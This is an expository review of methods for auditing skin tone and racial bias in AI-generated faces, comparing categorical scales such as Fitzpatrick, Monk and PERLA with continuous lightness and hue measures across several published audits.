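The error would affect few of GPT's faces, so it wouldn't change the finding that GPT mostly draws light-skinned people. It would matter much more for a generator that drew many people with dark skin.

### White faces in the middle of Monk's scale

DeepFace classed 96.4% of all the people as White, yet their mean Monk step ranged from 3.4 to 5.1, depending on the generator and prompt. Ulrich and colleagues' range for step 5 includes all of Fitzpatrick type II and most of type III, skin types that many White people have. A mean near 5 is therefore no evidence that the generator produced a racially mixed group, even though 5 on a ten-step scale sounds like medium brown.

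Balestri's two generators also rank differently by race than by skin tone. GPT generated 38 people whom DeepFace classed as Black, and Gemini generated none, so GPT is slightly more diverse by that measure. But about 245 of Gemini's faces were types IV to VI, compared with four of GPT's. DeepFace classed only 65 of Gemini's people as anything other than White, so Gemini's wider range of skin tones came mostly from tanned or olive-skinned people classed as White, who made up at least 180 of the 245.

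In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a larger audit. They generated 15,000 portraits with each of three generators, using prompts that mentioned an occupation, a place or a surname. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, classified each person's race, and separate software measured the colour of the visible skin.

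People classed as Black had an average lightness (L*) of 50.1 in images from Imagen 4 Fast, 48.0 in those from Flux Schnell and 31.5 in those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Under the usual ITA cutoffs, the first two averages would be type V and the third type VI. An audit that only counted how many people were classed as Black would miss this difference.

Mucher and colleagues also compared the racial mix for each prompt with US census figures, using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and expected shares, and it runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no groups in common. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, at 0.452, against 0.312 for Imagen and 0.310 for Flux. It also produced the darkest skin on average and the widest range of skin tones. Changing an audit's measure from racial accuracy to variety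 of skin tone would therefore move Stable Diffusion from last place to first.

The race labels are uncertain. On a sample of 300 images, agreement between two of the researchers had a kappa of 0.786, and their agreement with the software had an average kappa of 0.715. Agreement was much lower for the Hispanic category, partly because the software labeled some people Hispanic whom the researchers considered White.

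### Does make-up make women look darker?

Balestri suggests make-up and lighting as reasons why the women measured darker than the men, who more often appeared in flatter or cooler light. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on looking through the images, and the paper has no table of skin tone by sex.

The figures for each prompt fit the make-up explanation badly. GPT drew women 72.5% of the time for "someone" and 0.8% of the time for "a human being". If make-up made women measure much darker, the faces for "someone" should be clearly darker than those for "a human being". Instead, they have a lighter mean Monk step (3.42 against 3.50), and a larger share of them are types I and II (93.0% against 89.3%). Only their PERLA score is darker, and the difference is slight.

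Gemini's results fit no better. Almost all its images for "a person" and "someone" are of women, so the share of women can't explain why 28.4% of the "a person" images are type I or II, compared with 69.2% of the "someone" images. Balestri writes that both prompts gave darker skin on all three scales. But the images for "an individual", which showed more men, were darker on PERLA than those for "someone", and their share of types IV to VI was more than twice as high.

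Comparing prompts can't rule out a make-up effect, because the prompts may differ in other ways. Women could measure darker than men within every prompt even if the prompts with more women aren't darker overall. Balestri has published the images and measurements, so other researchers could compare women and men within each prompt. They could also measure the forehead separately from the cheeks, since blush should affect the forehead much less.

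Gemini drew far more women than GPT, so make-up might also explain part of the gap between the generators. It can't explain the whole gap if women's skin measures the same in both generators, and men's does too. The shares of women are closest in GPT's images for "someone" (72.5%) and Gemini's for "a human being" (86.5%). Even if every woman measured as type III or darker and every man as type I or II, those 14 extra percentage points of women would add only 14 points to the share of type III and above, and the actual gap is about 24 points. Heavier make-up in Gemini's images could account for the rest, but nobody has measured it.

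### Other generated faces on two scales

Nizam and Davis also charted their results on the Monk scale. For all four generators, skin tone varied with job status in the same way as on the Fitzpatrick scale. The six Fitzpatrick categories are therefore unlikely to have created the pattern, but lighting that varied with the job could produce it on both scales.

Ulrich and colleagues compared software with human raters on 551 images from an existing collection of computer-generated people. Researchers trained in skin typing labelled each image on both the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales. The team then measured the ITA of the face and forearm and converted it into a Monk step and a Fitzpatrick type. They counted a result as accurate if it differed from the human label by no more than 10% of the scale, and as "sufficiently" accurate if it differed by no more than 20%.

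| Part of the body and scale | Within 10% of the scale | Within 20% of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Face, Monk | 84% | 99% |
| Face, Fitzpatrick | 10% | 58% |
| Forearm, Monk | 89% | 99% |
| Forearm, Fitzpatrick | 67% | 92% |

Ulrich and colleagues conclude that Monk's scale works much better for this purpose, but the 10% tolerance for error favours it. An answer one step off on Monk's ten-step scale is off by 10% and still counts as accurate, while an answer one type off on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale is off by about 17% and does not.

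If the software is allowed to be one step off on both scales, it still scores higher for faces on Monk (84%) than on Fitzpatrick (58%), even though one step covers more of the Fitzpatrick scale. For forearms, it scores higher on Fitzpatrick (92%) than on Monk (89%). Having many images in the middle of the scale also raised the Monk scores. When the team gave every step equal weight, Monk accuracy for faces fell from 84% to 58%.

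The scale can't be the only reason for the poor Fitzpatrick result on faces, because the same cutoffs gave 67% exact matches on forearms. Ulrich and colleagues point to make-up, uneven lighting and the influence of hair and eye colour on the human labels. Their sampling method may also have contributed, because the software measured each face at just four points on the bridge of the nose, where a highlight could easily make the reading too light.

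## Can auditors measure skin colour without categories?

The Fitzpatrick, Monk and PERLA scales can give different results for the same faces because each divides a continuous range of colour in different places. Auditors can avoid these divisions by reporting the colour itself, usually as one number for lightness and another for how red or yellow the skin is. This shows differences that are lost when auditors only count types. It doesn't make the colour measurements more accurate, though, and auditors who want to say which people a generator leaves out usually still have to sort the faces into groups.

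### Lightness and hue angle

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, argue that any light-to-dark scale misses a second dimension of skin colour, which runs from red to yellow. They measure lightness with L* from the CIELAB colour space and the second dimension with the hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*) × 180 / π

A hue angle of 0 degrees is red and 90 degrees is yellow. Skin lies in between, and ranged from about 20 to 65 degrees among the volunteers whom Cook and colleagues measured with a colorimeter. A face with a* = 14 and b* = 18 has a hue angle of 52.1 degrees.

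Thong and colleagues chose L* over the individual typology angle (ITA) because the ITA ignores redness, a limitation that Chardon and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced it. They also avoided it because the ITA and the hue angle are both calculated from b*, so extra yellow would change both numbers.

The hue angle misses some differences in skin colour too, because it depends only on the ratio of b* to a*. Halving both values leaves it at 52.1 degrees, although the skin would look much greyer. It also can't distinguish skin that is less red from skin that is more yellow. Auditors can solve both problems by publishing L*, a* and b* for every face, which lets anyone calculate the hue angle, the ITA or the nearest swatch on any scale. Many already have these numbers. Balestri, for example, had a CIELAB colour for every face before matching it to swatches.

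### Faces that differ in hue but not in lightness

To show that hue adds information, Thong and colleagues measured 739 standardised portraits of people who had reported their own ethnicity. Lightness was enough to separate most Black people from most White people. Asian, Latino and White people had similar skin lightness, but Asian people were mostly at the yellow end of the hue range, while the hues of the other two groups varied more. A photo collection containing only Black and White people could therefore cover the whole range from light to dark and still lack many skin colours.

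The team then measured skin colour in two large collections of photographs and in 10,000 faces from each of two image generators. They counted a face as light if its L* was above 60 and as yellow if its hue angle was above 55 degrees.

| Faces | Light red | Light yellow | Dark red | Dark yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ, photographs | 47% | 27% | 19% | 6% |
| FFHQ, photographs | 53% | 13% | 29% | 5% |
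| StyleGAN3, trained on FFHQ | 53% | 13% | 29% | 5% |
| P2, trained on FFHQ | 53% | 12% | 30% | 5% |

Both generators reproduced the mix of skin colours in their training photographs almost exactly, which is good evidence that a generator can inherit an imbalance in hue as well as in lightness. This doesn't show what the right mix would be. Thong and colleagues recommend balancing the four groups, which makes equal shares the standard, but they don't compare the groups with any real population.

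Hue also affected how other software treated faces. When Twitter's image-cropping program chose between two people, it favoured lighter faces over darker ones and redder faces over yellower ones. The average ratings implied a preference of about 61% for lighter skin and 58% for redder skin. Thong and colleagues also tested Microsoft's smile detector on faces they had made redder. Its accuracy on people who weren't smiling fell from 81% to 70%. A test that varied only lightness would have missed this error.

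However, the four groups bring back the problem of dividing lines. The face with L* = 62, a* = 14 and b* = 18 counts as light red. If the generator draws it slightly darker and in warmer light, with L* = 60 and b* = 24, its hue angle rises to 59.7 degrees and it counts as dark yellow, the opposite corner of the table. The continuous values describe the change better, as a drop of 2 units in lightness and a rise of 7.6 degrees in hue angle.

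### Stigmatised identities in Stable Diffusion

*Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) used lightness and hue angle to compare skin tones in images from three versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers wrote prompts for 93 identities that psychologists had listed as stigmatised in the United States, including ethnic groups, illnesses, disabilities, religions and occupations. Each prompt asked for a front-facing photo in daylight against a neutral background, and each version generated 50 images per prompt. For comparison, the team also generated images of people with no stated identity.

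In a comparison of three Stable Diffusion versions, skin tones from the newest, SD XL, were 13.53% darker and 23.76% less red than those from the oldest, version 1.5.

| Average | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| L*, all stigmatised identities | 66.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| L*, no stated identity | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| L*, ethnic identities only | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Hue angle, all stigmatised identities | 41.7° | 44.3° | 51.6° |
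| Hue angle, no stated identity | 48.1° | 47.0° | 55.0° |

The phrase "23.76% less red" is misleading because 23.76% is the increase in the hue angle, from 41.7 to 51.6 degrees. If the colour stayed equally strong, that change would lower a*, the measure of redness, by about 17%.

Wilson and colleagues interpret the darkening as a growing association between stigma and dark skin. The averages don't support that for stigmatised identities in general, because images of people with no stated identity darkened by 8.6 units of L*, almost as much as the 9.0 units for stigmatised identities. In SD XL, the two groups differ by less than one unit.

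The evidence is much stronger for particular identities. Faces for the seven ethnic prompts darkened by 13.3 units between version 1.5 and SD XL. The average L* of Black or African American faces fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in SD XL, while the overall average fell by only 2 units. For "working class or poor", the average fell from 52.9 to 38.1, although this comes from one prompt with 50 images per version.

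Continuous values also show how varied the faces are. The standard deviation of L* was 10.9 in version 1.5 and 8.2 in SD XL, compared with 10.1 to 12.0 in three collections of real photographs. On average, SD XL's faces moved away from very light skin, but they varied less in lightness. An auditor who looked only at the average might have mistaken the change for an improvement in diversity. Some of the narrowing could come from more uniform lighting in SD XL, which the audit didn't measure separately.

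Wilson and colleagues also class skin with an L* of 60 or less as dark, and this threshold weakens their argument. They note that the two newer versions of the generator gave multiracial people dark skin, and see this as a sign that it assigns people of mixed ancestry to the more stigmatised group. But the average L* for people with no stated identity is also below 60 in both versions.

### Black faces in three newer generators

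Mucher and colleagues applied the same two measures to the portraits in their audit, which used 150 prompts and 100 images per prompt for each generator. They rejected Fitzpatrick's scale because it is based on how skin reacts to the sun and divides dark skin too coarsely. They rejected Monk's because critics had found that its tones varied too little and its colours were inconsistent, especially in print, and because they themselves had trouble telling its closest colours apart when sampling pixels.

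The complaint about print matters little when software audits digital images. The similarity of some colours is more relevant, but an auditor could merge the closest steps. A better reason to use continuous values is that they preserve differences within a racial group, such as the gap of nearly 19 units of L* between the faces classed as Black from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and those from Imagen 4 Fast.

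The race count is still necessary because the average skin lightness of people classed as Black doesn't show how rare they were. Imagen generated only 172 portraits of people classed as Black out of 15,000, about 1%, and their skin was lighter than in Stable Diffusion's portraits of people classed as Black.

Continuous values also let Mucher and colleagues compare skin colour with income. In Flux Schnell's images, Black people tended to have lighter skin when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or a surname. Among the occupations, however, lighter skin had no statistically significant association with higher typical earnings. Faces were relatively light for some lower-paid, stereotypically female jobs, such as nail technician.

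Counting skin types can miss small shifts like these. In another example, *TrueSkin* found that the image generator FLUX.1-dev tended to produce deeper skin when the prompt mentioned braided hair, even if it also specified pale skin. If the deeper tone still fell within the same category, only a continuous measure would detect the change.

### One face, three cameras

A precise measurement of skin colour in an image can still be wrong. Cook and colleagues measured the lightness of eight people's faces in photos taken on the same day with three different devices. On average, the faces were 21.7 units of L* darker on one device than on another. This difference is larger than the gap between Stable Diffusion and Imagen in the audit by Mucher and colleagues, so a difference in how the generators imitate exposure and lighting could in principle explain the whole gap. All the prompts asked for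 a standard ID photo with a clean background, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mucher and colleagues warn that lighting and shadows can distort their measurements.

The people who rated Cook's photographs allowed for most of the difference between devices, which changed their ratings by the equivalent of only 2 to 4 units of L*. But they rated White people about two steps lighter on a ten-step scale than Black people with the same measured skin lightness, a gap equivalent to 13 units of L* on one scale and 18 on Monk's. The photographs showed only eight people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the raters' errors came mainly from the photographed person's race, unlike the software's, which came mainly from the image.

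Human ratings would therefore be a useful check on the gap that Mucher and colleagues found. Since all the faces in that comparison were classed as Black, the raters' racial bias should affect the three generators about equally. If raters who didn't know which generator made each face also judged Stable Diffusion's faces to be much darker than the others, lighting would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

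Hue is less affected than lightness by some lighting errors. When Thong and colleagues used software to change the direction and strength of the light on a face, lightness (L*) changed by up to 6 units while the hue angle stayed stable. They didn't change the colour of the light, which affects hue more. In the earlier example, warmer light raised the hue angle by 7.6 degrees, about three quarters of the change that Wilson and colleagues found between version 1.5 and SD XL. A warmer photographic style could have caused much of that change, especially since the hue of people with no stated identity shifted in the same direction.

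Make-up can also affect the hue angle more than the ITA. Blush that raised a* from 14 to 18 would lower the example face's hue angle from 52.1 to 45 degrees without changing its ITA.

The L* value also depends on how auditors reduce a face to one colour. Thong's method, like one that Schneider and colleagues tested, keeps only the three lightest of five groups of skin pixels. Mucher and colleagues average all the skin pixels. If a face had five equally large groups with L* values of 40, 48, 55, 60 and 64, Thong's method would give 59.7 and averaging all the pixels would give 53.4. Readers therefore can't safely compare L* values from different audits. The average for Black people was 32.7 in SD XL and 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, but the two teams processed the pixels differently, so this doesn't show that the newer generator produces darker skin.

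### Does undertone matter socially?

Skin lightness clearly matters for how people treat one another, but there is less evidence that undertone does. Branigan, Nunez and colleagues (2023) found in *Variation in Skin Red and Yellow Undertone* that people perceive red and yellow undertones consistently. In some social settings, people with yellower skin were more likely to expect discrimination, even after the researchers accounted for lightness. Lightness was still the strongest and most consistent predictor.

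Wilson and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people with yellower skin are more likely to experience discrimination, and treat SD XL's less red faces as a sign of greater bias. That goes too far, because the study measured the discrimination people expected, not how often they experienced it. Their reasoning also fits their results badly. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion, faces with stigmatised identities were redder on average than faces with no stated identity, which would make theirs the less disadvantaged undertone.

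Yellower skin can also look healthier. In *Skin Color Preferences in a Malaysian Chinese Population*, participants who adjusted faces to look as healthy as possible made them yellower and redder, and changed the yellowness more. The results of such studies seem to depend on culture and method. *Skin coloration is a culturally-specific cue for attractiveness, healthiness, and youthfulness* used natural differences in skin colour instead of edited faces, and found no evidence that redder faces seem healthier or more attractive.

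Undertone affects how light a face looks. Tanaka and Mizokami (2019), in *Brightness Perception of Face in Different Type of Skin Color*, gave one Japanese woman's face the average skin colours of several populations and varied the hue. At the same measured lightness, redder skin tended to look brighter and yellower skin darker, although the effect was weaker for darker faces. Faces from two generators with the same average L* could therefore look slightly lighter or darker than each other. This is a good reason to record hue even in an audit mainly about light and dark skin.

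Khan and colleagues concluded that the social meaning of undertone is still less clear than that of lightness. Mucher and colleagues thought undertone might not yet matter to policymakers, so they used hue mainly to measure how varied the faces were.

### Why groups come back

An average L* of 57.5 means little to most readers, while "8% of the people had dark skin" is easy to understand. Averages can also mislead, because a generator that draws half its people with an L* of 30 and half with 70 has the same average as one that draws everyone at 50. Auditors can show the difference by plotting every face, or by printing sample colours, such as those of the lightest tenth, the middle and the darkest tenth.

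Continuous audits also lack a reference distribution. Mucher and colleagues compared racial shares with the US census but could compare skin colours only between generators. Wilson and colleagues used collections of portraits and internet photographs, none of which represents a population. Even a good national survey with colorimeters wouldn't solve this problem, because a colorimeter measures skin under its own light, so its readings aren't directly comparable with the skin colours in a generated portrait.

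Laws and fairness tests usually refer to groups, so Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, start with continuous measurements and use the data to decide where to divide them. Their program searches for the groups whose outcomes differ most, giving more weight to larger groups. They tested it on a model that predicted whether annotators had called women in photographs "attractive", a label the researchers chose as an example of bias.

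With Thong's dividing lines at L* = 60 and a hue angle of 55 degrees, only one of the four groups was at a clear disadvantage. With lines chosen from the data, two groups were. The model classified women in the second disadvantaged group as attractive about 20 percentage points less often than average, but Thong's lines had hidden this difference by grouping them with other women.

Shilova and colleagues divided the faces into six groups by individual typology angle (ITA). The usual Fitzpatrick cutoffs captured about 85% as much of the variation in outcomes as the best cutoffs the program could find. The bias in this case grew steadily from light to dark skin, and ordinary categories lose fairly little information about a bias of that kind.

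An auditor of image generators could use the same method to find the skin colours that differ most between prompts for judges and prompts for janitors. But dividing lines chosen to maximise a difference will exaggerate it if the auditor measures it on the same images. Shilova and colleagues checked their groups on a second photo collection, where the groups still worked well. An auditor could likewise measure the difference on a fresh batch of images.

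### Scales built from measured skin

Auditors can also keep a short scale but choose its colours from measurements of real people. Cook and colleagues did this for their Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale, using 2,517 colorimeter readings of faces. They spaced ten swatches evenly in lightness, from L* = 20 to L* = 70, then gave each one the hue and colour strength typical of skin that light.

In a test with 1,747 people who rated their own skin, one step on the CST scale corresponded to 4.9 units of lightness (L*), compared with 7.4 on Monk's scale and 14.7 on Fitzpatrick's questionnaire. The CST swatches they chose were also closer to their measured skin colour than the Monk swatches were, particularly for lighter skin. But showing the swatches on a white background instead of a grey one changed the average CST rating by more than a full step.

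The CST scale also has only one dimension. It pairs each lightness with one realistic hue, so two people with equally light skin but different undertones have to share a swatch. When volunteers rated their own skin, a 45-degree difference in hue, about the full range among them, changed the rating by little more than one step.

The cosmetics company L'Oréal has a chart that includes undertone. Khan and colleagues describe its 66 swatches as a grid of eleven levels of darkness and six undertones from pink to yellow. The levels are 5 to 8 units of L* apart, a much more even spacing than PERLA's. When 384 people used the chart to rate photographs, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the lightness of the pixels. The raters exaggerated the differences, though, choosing swatches too dark for dark-skinned people and too light for light-skinned people.

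People may find the 66 swatches in the L'Oréal chart hard to use consistently, as Weir and colleagues found with the 138 in the Pantone guide. Software can match a face to any number of swatches, so an auditor could use the chart to report both lightness and undertone in colours that readers can see. The matches would still depend on how well the software corrected for lighting.
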